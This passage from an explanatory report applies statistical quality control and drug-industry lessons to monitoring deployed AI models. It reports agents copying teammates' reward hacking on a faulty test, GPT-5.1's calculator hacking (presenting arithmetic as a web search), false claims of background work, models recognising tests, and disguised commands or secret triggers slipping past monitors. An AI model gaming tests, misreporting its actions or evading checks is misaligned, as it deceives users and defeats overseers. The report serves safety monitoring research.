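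A laboratory can use both kinds of baseline. Limits based on recent weeks are suited to detecting sudden faults, while a comparison with the first month after release shows the total change in the model's behavior. The laboratory should reset the first-month baseline only after someone has explained the change and judged it acceptable. The specification limit should not change when either baseline does.

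### Cheating that spreads between agents

Dependence between agents can be much stronger than dependence between weeks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they shared a record of their work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

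In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The models' weights never changed. A laboratory that tested the agents one at a time would have measured about 7% throughout, so its fixed questions should include some that let the model see other agents' work. A small change in wording also mattered. Of the agents working alone that read a sentence saying code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read that sentence.

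This kind of spread makes counts of violations misleading. If violations by the 256 agents in a network have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the count is about 14 times that for independent agents (1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75). The 256 agents then provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The laboratory should calculate control limits with the network as the unit and check whether a burst of violations came from one early cheat.

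Vaid's results may not apply to every system. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behavior seems to have spread through a group of agents, although it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another.

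### Systems that learn after release

So far, a model's weights have stayed fixed between updates, so a laboratory can attach a version number to every turn. Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its own weights as it works, would remove this convenience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes this from looking up stored notes about a user. Someone can delete a note that causes trouble, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. Continual learning had not yet reached the leading models at scale when the article appeared in January 2026.

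The article gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The model gradually learns to give way when people object. No engineer has changed it and no user has attacked it, but its behavior no longer matches the results of the refusal tests run before release.

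In such a system, a change in users' requests also changes the model. If more users asked about hacking in June, the July model would differ as a result, and reweighting July's results to match May's mix of requests would not undo what the model had learned.

Fixed questions would become more important, but the model might learn from them and get better at passing the test without getting safer. To prevent this, the laboratory could save a copy of the weights each day and test the copy with learning switched off. Running the same stored requests through the copies from day 1 and day 30 would show how learning had changed the model, separately from any change in its users.

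The Oxford article suggests limiting how much a model may change from the version evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it changes more, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. Both ideas resemble a drug maker's change controls, but the article says neither is fully developed. The limit is the harder of the two to specify, because a large change in the weights may barely affect behavior, while a small one may make the model comply with a request it used to refuse. For now, limiting changes in measured behavior would be safer, with a separate limit for each kind of violation.

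## Known failures too rare to chart

Charts and fixed questions work only if the model fails often enough for the laboratory to count the failures. A laboratory may grade turns for months without finding any of the worst failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. It then has to work out how much a clean record proves and whether other evidence could prove more.

### The rule of three

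Suppose each turn independently fails with probability p. The chance that n graded turns contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a laboratory that grades 300,000 turns and finds no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million turns without a failure. At 300,000 graded turns a week, that is 100 weeks, and the laboratory would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

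The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the laboratory needs 60 million clean turns. Finding one failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the laboratory would need about 47 million turns instead of 30 million.

Even a model that meets the limit will often fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20 million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million turns without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its rate must be about 1 in 134 million.

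Replaying old conversations is quicker than waiting for new ones, but it takes just as many to find a rare failure. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

### Charting the gaps between failures

Suppose a model fails once per million turns. A laboratory that grades 300,000 turns a week would find a failure about every three weeks, and about three-quarters of weeks would have none. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* explains that when more than half the points are zero, the median is also zero, and rules based on runs of points on one side of the median stop working. It suggests plotting the gaps between events instead, which here means the number of graded turns from one failure to the next. Short gaps suggest that the model has become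 worse, and long gaps suggest that it has improved.

If failures are independent and their rate is constant, the gaps follow an exponential distribution. With an average gap of θ, the chance of a gap shorter than L is

1 − e^(−L/θ)

The usual 3σ limits leave a 0.135% chance of a false alarm on each side. Setting the formula equal to 0.00135, with θ at a million turns, gives a lower limit of 1,351 turns, so the chart signals a worse model only when two failures occur within 1,351 graded turns of each other.

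This chart is very insensitive. If the failure rate rises fivefold, the average gap falls to 200,000 turns, but each gap still has only a 0.67% chance of being shorter than 1,351 turns and triggering the alarm. On average, the laboratory would see about 150 failures before the alarm, which would take almost 30 million graded turns, or 99 weeks.

Pooling gaps helps a great deal. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (Fang, Khoo and Lee, 2013) describes a chart on which each point is the total length of several consecutive gaps. When nothing has changed, four short gaps in a row are much rarer than one, so the alarm limit can be much closer to the average. The paper compares such charts by the number of events before an alarm, because a point that pools four gaps uses up four events. The table also counts failures before an alarm, and the limits in every row are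 set to give one false alarm per 740 failures.

| Gaps pooled in each point | Alarm if they total less than | Average failures before detecting a fivefold rise | Weeks at 300,000 turns a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,351 turns | 149 | 99 |
| 2 | 75,000 turns | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 313,000 turns | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 687,000 turns | 9 | 6 |

The false-alarm rate in the table is stricter than a laboratory needs, because 740 failures would take 47 years at the original rate. If the laboratory accepted one false alarm every five years, the four-gap chart would detect the fivefold rise in about three weeks instead of six.

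Smaller changes still take too long to detect. With the limits in the table, the four-gap chart would take two and a half years to detect a doubling. Fang and colleagues report that CUSUM and EWMA charts of the gaps detect small and moderate changes faster than simple pooling does, but these charts also need failures as data.

The laboratory also has to estimate the average gap between failures. Collecting 30 failures would take about 100 weeks, and limits based on so few are unreliable. For one chart design in *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025), limits based on 30 baseline observations gave an average run length of about 340 points, which varied between baselines with a standard deviation of 136. With 2,000 observations, the standard deviation was 23.

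The number of turns the laboratory checks limits how quickly the chart can detect a rise. For an assistant that handles 100 million turns a day, the four-gap chart would detect the fivefold rise in under half an hour if the laboratory could find every failure. Ordinary software can search all traffic for failures that leave a definite trace, such as a deletion command in a log. Failures that take judgment to recognize are harder to find, because a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise 1,000 false alarms for each real failure.

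### How drug makers assure sterility

Makers of injectable drugs have a similar problem. They often test 20 units from a batch for microbes. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, all 20 units will be clean about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Prince's *USP Sterility Test* gives pass rates of 98% when 0.1% of the batch is contaminated and 14% when 10% is. If all 20 units are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%, on the contamination rate. This agrees with a 2019 article in *Pharmaceutical Technology*, which says the test can reliably detect contamination once it reaches 15% to 20% of units.

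Testing a whole batch for sterility would leave nothing to sell. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* adds that even if every unit passed, this would not prove the batch sterile, because some microbes might not grow under the test's conditions.

The US pharmacopeia's chapter *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* defines a sterile batch as one in which the likelihood of a contaminated unit is "acceptably remote". The usual target is a one-in-a-million chance that a unit is contaminated. To show by testing that a batch meets it, a manufacturer would need to test 3 million units and find none contaminated. Manufacturers have several ways to avoid testing that many.

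**Validated sterilization.** Heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. Suppose each minute at 121°C kills 90% of the most resistant spores still alive. If a bottle starts with 100 spores, eight minutes of heating leaves an average of 100 × 10^−8, or one surviving spore per million bottles. Engineers can estimate this without observing such a rare survival. They measure the kill rate on test strips that each carry a million spores, many of which survive the first few minutes, and extrapolate.

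**Release on process data.** Once a manufacturer has validated the sterilizing conditions, it can check that every load reached them. It has to measure the temperature in the coldest part of the chamber, which at Devonport would have been the lower trays. According to PIC/S's *Annex 17, Parametric Release*, the sterility test can detect only a major failure. The annex lets authorities approve a product's release without the test, but only if the manufacturer shows that each load met the validated conditions. PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release* also requires the whole system for assuring sterility to be "fully robust and capable". The *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025) applies the idea more widely, allowing process data to replace some or all tests on finished chemical and biological products.

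**Media fills.** Some drugs would not survive heat sterilization, so staff fill the containers under sterile conditions instead. To test the filling line, the manufacturer runs it with nutrient broth in place of the drug while staff carry out their usual interventions, such as clearing a jam. It then keeps the containers warm and looks for any that turn cloudy. If 5,000 containers all stay clear, the contamination rate is probably below 0.06%. That bound is still far above one in a million, but it is 250 times lower than a 20-unit test can give.

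**Virus-spiking studies.** Drugs made in animal cells can contain viruses. The manufacturer builds a small copy of each purification step, adds a large, known amount of virus and measures how much is left. If three steps work by different mechanisms and each leaves one particle in 100,000, together they leave one in 10^15. If the material for one dose could have contained a billion particles, one particle would be expected to remain per million doses.

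### What an AI laboratory could copy

Spiking seems the most useful of these methods because many serious failures require two things to go wrong. Suppose an agent can delete a database only if it issues the command and a separate program fails to block it. In one week, the laboratory grades 300,000 turns and finds no unauthorized deletion commands, so the rate of attempts is probably below 1 in 100,000. It also sends 300 planted deletion commands to the blocking program, which stops them all, so the program probably misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a rate of harm below 1 in 10 million turns.

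Direct observation took 100 weeks to reach the same bound. Combining two bounds gives slightly lower confidence, at 90% or more, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

The planted commands must be at least as hard to block as real ones. A virus in a spiking study cannot disguise itself, but a model trying to delete a database might write the command in an unusual form, and the blocking program could then miss it despite having stopped every planted command.

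Adding more defenses helps less if they share a weakness. Three checks that each miss 1% of attempts would together miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent. But if one attempt in 1,000 contains a disguise that fools all three, at least one in 1,000 will get through. This could easily happen if all three checks are language models with similar training. The laboratory should send each planted command through the complete chain and count how many reach the end, instead of multiplying the checks' individual miss rates.

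The closest equivalent of a media fill is running the agent in a copy of a customer's system that contains nothing valuable and records every forbidden action. The laboratory can add broken tools and conflicting instructions, just as staff clear jams during a media fill. The weakness is evaluation awareness, since the agent, unlike microbes, may recognize the test and change its behavior.

Release on process data requires a condition that the laboratory can check on every turn and that reliably prevents the failure. Limits on access meet this requirement for some actions. For example, an agent cannot delete a database without its password, and software can confirm before every turn that the agent does not have it. But limits on access cannot stop a model from writing dangerous instructions or misusing access that it needs for its job.

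For those failures, the laboratory would need an internal measurement of the model that reliably separates safe responses from harmful ones, and Kaplan's readings of internal activity are not specific enough to do that.

AI laboratories also have no equivalent of the spore's survival curve. Engineers can extrapolate from common survivals to rare ones because heat kills spores in the same way across the whole range. A violation that occurs once in 1,000 turns may be a careless mistake, while one that occurs once in 10 million turns may come from an unusual combination of instructions, so reducing the first kind might not affect the second. Without a physical model connecting the two, researchers have tried to estimate rare failures statistically.

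### Sampling from a worse model

A failure can be rare because few people make the request that causes it, or because the model, which chooses its words partly at random, seldom responds badly to a common request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied the second kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

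| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks the likeliest word | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader seldom makes this mistake on plain refusals, but it might do so more often on other models' replies.

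Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, in which they draw replies from an altered model that misbehaves often and then correct for the alteration. They made the altered model by steering, which means changing the original model's internal activity as it writes, in this case to suppress refusals. The estimate from k replies is

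estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the grader labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and q(x) is the probability that the steered model would. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the reply's weight.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two kinds of harmful reply to a request, and all replies of the same kind have the same weight.

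| Kind of harmful reply | Probability under the original model | Probability under the steered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the instructions at once | 2 in a million | 1 in 5 | 0.00001 |
| Gives a warning, then the instructions | 8 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 |

The method works very well for the first kind. A sample of 1,000 steered replies contains about 200 of this kind, and 200 × 0.00001 / 1,000 gives the correct rate of 2 in a million, with a standard error of about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need 125 million replies to be as precise.

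The second kind causes trouble because steering hardly makes it more common. About 90% of the time, the 1,000 steered replies contain no failures of this kind, and the laboratory estimates a total rate of 2 in a million when the true rate is 10 in a million. Otherwise, they usually contain one, which adds 0.08/1,000, or 80 in a million, and makes the estimate about eight times too high. The average estimate over many runs is correct, but a typical run gives only a fifth of the true rate. That low estimate also looks precise, because it is based on 200 harmful replies that all have the same weight.

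Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the steered model close to the original. They blended the two models' probabilities at each word, or steered only the opening words and let the original model finish the reply. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests. With 1,000 replies per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions.

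This method of estimating rare failures is useful, but the researchers could check it only on fairly common ones. Their comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which sampling found no harmful replies, and ten thousand sampled replies are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 10 million. Some of the estimates are far too low for anyone to check. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply.

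One rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. It was the riskiest of 25 versions that another model wrote without trying to get around refusals. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to users, who phrase requests in many ways.

Long answers may also be a problem, because each steered word multiplies the reply's weight by a factor. Small differences compound, and a few replies can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations but did not test this. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which a laboratory has for its own models but outside auditors usually lack.

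### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

To estimate the risk from future users, a laboratory has to know how the probability of failure varies between requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each request in a small set and used the highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

The method assumes that the highest failure probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. For example, if the worst request in 100 fails with a probability of about 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of about 10^−4, the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst in 10,000 will fail with a probability of 10^−2 and the worst in 100,000 with a probability of 10^−1. A laboratory that tried each of the first 1,000 requests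 once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the set of 100,000 would contain a request that fails one time in ten.

The exponent doesn't have to halve. The researchers convert each failure probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores rise by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in requests. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern for many distributions, but doesn't guarantee that the ten points are far enough into the tail for it to hold.

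In the main test, Jones and colleagues used another model to generate 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that a Claude model would respond to each request with a particular harmful sentence. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Among misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were that close. Some misses were very large, and the error across the main test, averaged on a log scale, was a factor of about 50. For safety, overestimates are better than underestimates, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

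The researchers also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But when no prompt in the small set had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the method was off by 14 points and the bell curve by 18. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a laboratory most needs a forecast.

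All the forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change, or when attackers adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates and found them accurate on held-out requests, but they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random. For most held-out requests, the test set therefore contained other rewordings of the same request, which makes forecasting easier than it would be with a new kind of customer.

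Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability while a model is in use. This would give a laboratory a measured value to chart for a failure it has never seen, but sampling 500 replies to each of 600 recent requests would use the whole weekly budget of 300,000 graded turns. The laboratory could grade fewer turns by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest.

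### When nobody can find an example

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the altered model never produces the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that might still work then. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular next word or word fragment. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types to find the true probabilities. They then selected events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

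Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to cause the event. The other two estimated the event's probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, even though none of those inputs had caused it. The better of these two split the activity into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent and paired every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs can produce about 4 billion artificial ones.

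Importance sampling was the most accurate on average, followed by recombining. A method based on a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every event. The researchers ranked the methods after adjusting each one's estimates using the true probabilities of other events. A laboratory estimating the chance of sabotage would not have true probabilities to adjust with.

Wu and Hilton still think methods based on internal activity are worth pursuing, because search has a limit that more computing power may not overcome. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

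A model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase could be just as hard to search for failures. Neither sampling nor a forecast based on the riskiest ordinary requests would reveal the problem. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to understand how the model produces its responses well enough to predict a failure they had never seen. Until they can, limiting the model's access is a better safeguard, because an agent without the database password cannot delete the database, whatever phrase it reads.

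## Finding failures that no chart tracks

All the methods so far start from a failure that somebody has already named. If a model starts misbehaving in some other way, every chart can stay flat. Drug makers have the same weakness, and it let two dangerous substances reach patients.

### An unidentified peak in valsartan

Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient of the blood-pressure drug valsartan. In November 2011 it approved a process change, including a new solvent, to raise yields and cut costs. The FDA's warning letter *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018) faults the company for not considering whether the solvent's breakdown products could form impurities that damage DNA, or whether it needed new tests to detect them. The new process did produce one such impurity, NDMA, a nitrosamine and probable human carcinogen.

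The company tested for leftover solvents by chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and shows each one as a peak. The results for 2012 validation batches include at least one unidentified peak in the region where NDMA would appear. The company told inspectors it had noticed a peak there and taken it for noise. Regulators weren't looking for NDMA either. According to EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*, nobody had recognized nitrosamines as potential impurities in this class of drugs.

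The problem surfaced on June 6, 2018, when a customer complained of an unknown peak in its own solvent tests. By then the impurities may have been in finished valsartan products for up to four years, according to the FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*. The agency developed tests for nitrosamines and shared them with manufacturers and other regulators. The FDA then announced that a third nitrosamine had been found in losartan, a related drug. EMA's *Nitrosamines* now requires European companies to evaluate the risk of nitrosamines in their medicines and test for them.

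Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have required more than the industry's usual practice. The FDA replied that this practice may not meet the rules.

### Heparin that passed its potency test

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In early 2008, dialysis patients in the United States had severe allergic reactions to it, and some died. The cause was probably oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. The FDA (2008) told reporters that OSCS made up roughly 2% to 50% of the active ingredient in some samples.

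The standard potency test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) explain in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* that the adulterated heparin passed because OSCS also slows clotting. Somebody apparently added the OSCS on purpose to save money, although the FDA never found the source.

Reports from clinics exposed the problem. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a history of the case by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, puts the first report to the FDA on January 4. Investigators initially suspected a medical device. By January 9 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had linked the reactions to heparin from one company, Baxter, which began a recall on January 17. The FDA published screening tests on March 6 and identified OSCS on March 17.

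That June, the US pharmacopeia added identity tests to its heparin standard. In 2009 it replaced the clotting test with a more specific one and tightened the limits on impurities. One identity test uses nuclear magnetic resonance, which produces a spectrum of signals from a sample's molecules. An operator checks that five groups of signals are present and that several other regions of the spectrum are empty. A signal in a region that should be empty probably comes from an impurity, so the test can detect impurities that nobody has listed. FDA's *Heparin for Drug and Medical Device Use* (2013) also recommended testing every lot of unrefined heparin for OSCS.

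Huahai had evidence of its problem on file for six years and did not follow it up. The old clotting test for heparin gave no evidence of a problem, so repeating it more often would not have helped.

### Auditing without a list

A grader that checks only whether a model lied about a tool has the same limitation as the clotting test, because a model can pass while doing something else wrong. In an open-ended audit, an AI model reads conversations and reports anything that looks like misbehavior. Software groups similar reports, since one odd answer may mean nothing while 30 similar ones probably share a cause. People then decide which groups show real, new problems.

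Another approach, as in heparin's identity test, is to describe correct behavior and flag everything else. This could work for an agent with a narrow job. If an agent that handles refunds should only look up orders, read the refund policy and issue payments, software can flag any other action, even one nobody predicted. A general assistant has too many acceptable ways to respond for a laboratory to write such a description, so it needs auditors that can exercise judgment.

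### Unhappy users as a lead

Auditors find more if they know where to look. In the January 2026 work that also compared generations of graders, Sheahan used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged, then check whether ChatGPT had done something that might explain it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

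A user's reaction can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the response alone. One person asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing everything. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight turns in a row, until the user objected. Each message was harmless on its own, so a grader that read only the last one would probably have passed it.

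The AI judges also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to expect. For example, they found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o and less likely to make untrue statements. This is good evidence that the judges detect real patterns, but not that they would notice a pattern people had missed.

A doubled violation rate makes worsening mood a useful lead, but most violations could still occur in other conversations. If the mood worsened in one conversation in ten, and those conversations were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would make up only about 18% of the conversations with violations (0.2/1.1).

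The signal is weakest when the model's misbehavior pleases the user, as with flattery or help with harming someone else. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed it only because the message described the user's distress, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch".

Users also can't react to harm they don't know about, such as a security flaw in working code, and nobody may be watching an agent that works overnight. The method can't screen a model before release by replaying conversations either, because each replay ends with the new model's response, before any user can react to it.

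Sheahan did not use the users' mood as a training target. This matters because a model trained to keep people happy might learn to flatter them, which would improve their mood and hide the fault.

### Calculator hacking

Auditing a random sample avoids depending on users' reactions, and Williams and colleagues took this approach in the automated audit in their replay study. The only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series was calculator hacking (passing off arithmetic as a web search), which appeared with GPT-5.1.

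Users would have had little reason to complain, since the arithmetic could well be right. The researchers classify the behavior as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Training may therefore have favored the behavior because the existing checks missed it, much as whoever adulterated the heparin had reason to choose a substance that passed the clotting test.

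Williams and colleagues found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They ran this test retrospectively and describe it as limited evidence from a single, fairly common behavior. They already knew about calculator hacking, which makes it easier to recognize in an audit's output.

An audit of replayed conversations can find only behavior that the replay reproduces, and the replay for GPT-5.4 greatly underestimated how often calculator hacking occurs. If the behavior had been new with that model, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained three or four cases, compared with about 70 in the same amount of production traffic. A laboratory should therefore repeat the audit on real traffic soon after release. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehavior.

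### How common a new failure must be

Finding nothing is informative only if the audit would probably have found something. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues defined a detection threshold: the lowest rate at which a new kind of misbehavior would almost certainly appear at least ten times in the sample. After their Bonferroni correction for up to ten new kinds, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of falling short of ten appearances. The threshold θ is therefore the smallest rate for which

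Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005

where N is the number of sampled turns. With N at about 700,000, θ is 2.86 per 100,000. A kind of misbehavior at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average. On a service with 100 million turns a day, it would occur about 2,900 times a day, so the audit could miss something that happens quite often.

The calculation assumes perfect recall, meaning that the audit always recognizes a new kind of failure that appears ten times or more. The table shows the effect of changing this and other assumptions. The third and fourth rows are for an audit that recognizes each case independently and needs ten recognized cases to identify a new kind.

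| Assumption | Threshold per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| As registered | 2.9 |
| Up to 100 new kinds instead of ten | 3.4 |
| The audit recognizes half of the cases | 5.7 |
| The audit recognizes one case in five | 14 |
| 200,000 turns instead of 700,000 | 10 |
| The audit cannot recognize this kind of misbehavior | None |

Recall matters far more than the assumed number of new kinds, which has little effect. If the auditing model classifies a behavior as normal, the audit will miss it however large the sample is. Even if the audit flagged all ten cases, wrongly flagging 0.1% of turns would leave a reviewer to recognize ten related cases among about 700 false alarms. The reviewer could easily dismiss the ten cases as noise, as Huahai did with its peak.

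A laboratory could measure recall by leaving a known violation off the auditors' list and checking whether they rediscover it. One candidate is GPT-5.4's false claim to be working in the background, which occurred in 8.3 of every 100,000 turns and would therefore appear about 58 times in 700,000 turns. The test would be too easy if the auditing model had learned about the violation from published reports, so the laboratory should also plant some invented kinds of violation.

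The result also depends on what counts as new. Williams and colleagues counted only behavior that did not fit any of their existing categories. Narrow categories make new behavior easier to notice. A laboratory with a single category for dishonesty would never find a new kind of lie, and would see calculator hacking only as a small rise in an existing rate.

Finally, the threshold applies only to the two weeks and the kinds of traffic that the researchers sampled. They left out Codex and the API, so finding nothing new in ChatGPT gives little reassurance about coding agents or other companies' products.

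### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal failures that neither a chart nor an audit covers. According to GAO, US drug manufacturers generally have to send the FDA any adverse-event reports they receive, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Manufacturers must also investigate complaints about quality, and failing to do this properly was the first violation in the FDA's letter to Huahai. An AI laboratory could similarly require a named person to investigate every report of serious harm and record the outcome.

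Many drug reports lack the details needed to find a cause. GAO examined 94 reports of deaths associated with heparin and found that only 13 gave a lot number. The FDA judged that heparin had probably caused three of the deaths, but could not tell whether the heparin in those cases was contaminated. An AI laboratory that records the configuration with every turn can avoid much of this problem by attaching that record and the conversation to each complaint. It would still lack these details when the complaint comes from someone outside the conversation, such as the recipient of a scam message.

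The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how often a model fails, because it depends on how many people notice failures and report them. Complaints are more useful for comparisons. The CDC compared 21 dialysis centers that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that reactions were associated with Baxter's heparin. A laboratory could similarly compare complaints with randomly chosen conversations. If 60 of 80 complaints about lost files involved one version of the system prompt, but only 20% of all file-editing conversations used it, the laboratory would investigate that version first.

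Reports work best for harm that is quick and unusual. Several dialysis patients collapsing within a few weeks attracted attention, but cancers caused by contaminated valsartan would not have. EMA's *EU Review of Sartans with Nitrosamine impurities* estimated that, in the worst case, the contamination would cause about 30 extra cancers in a group of 100,000 patients, when roughly half the group would get cancer at some point anyway. Doctors could not have noticed so small an increase. The complaint that exposed NDMA came from a company that ran its own chemical tests. AI laboratories should likewise give particular weight to reports from business customers and researchers who test models systematically, since slightly worse medical advice might never lead to a recognizable complaint from a patient.

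### Adding a new failure to the list

Once people confirm a new kind of misbehavior, the laboratory has to decide whether its specification forbids it. Sheahan expects some discoveries to reveal gaps in the specification, in which case the laboratory must either amend it or accept the behavior.

The laboratory then needs a grader for the new violation, because the number of cases an audit finds doesn't show how often the violation occurs. Williams and colleagues add a new type to their list, write and freeze instructions for a grader, and count the cases in the whole sample. For calculator hacking, the laboratory would have to check that the grader doesn't flag honest web searches that involve numbers.

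Running the new grader on stored conversations would show when the behavior began and which configurations it affects. The laboratory should include configurations it doesn't suspect. Huahai concluded that NDMA affected only one of its manufacturing processes, but the FDA found it in batches from another process that did not use the solvent Huahai had blamed. The FDA also criticized Huahai for replacing an unreliable test for a different ingredient without rechecking the batches it had released based on the old results.

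Auditors who find one failure should also look for related ones, just as regulators searched for other nitrosamines after finding NDMA. A model that reports web searches it never ran might also report reading files it never opened.

After that, the laboratory needs to give the new violation a severity rating, a limit based on the harm it does, and a baseline for its chart. It can also add some of the cases to its fixed questions, if the users consent. None of this makes the model behave better. OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4, and the rate still tripled.

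## Acting on an alarm: investigation, rollback and recall

Drug makers write down in advance how staff must respond to a bad result, because a manager with a valuable batch waiting to ship has a strong incentive to explain the result away. An AI laboratory with a release date to meet has the same incentive.

### Alert and action limits

Manufacturers often set two limits based on a process's past variation. A result beyond the alert limit is unusual enough that someone should look at it. A result beyond the action limit requires a response the company has defined in advance. A batch can be beyond both limits and still meet its specification. For hateful content, the upper control limit of 30.5 per 100,000 turns calculated earlier could serve as the action limit, with an alert limit at 26.2, two standard deviations above the average. Both are well below the example specification limit of 50.

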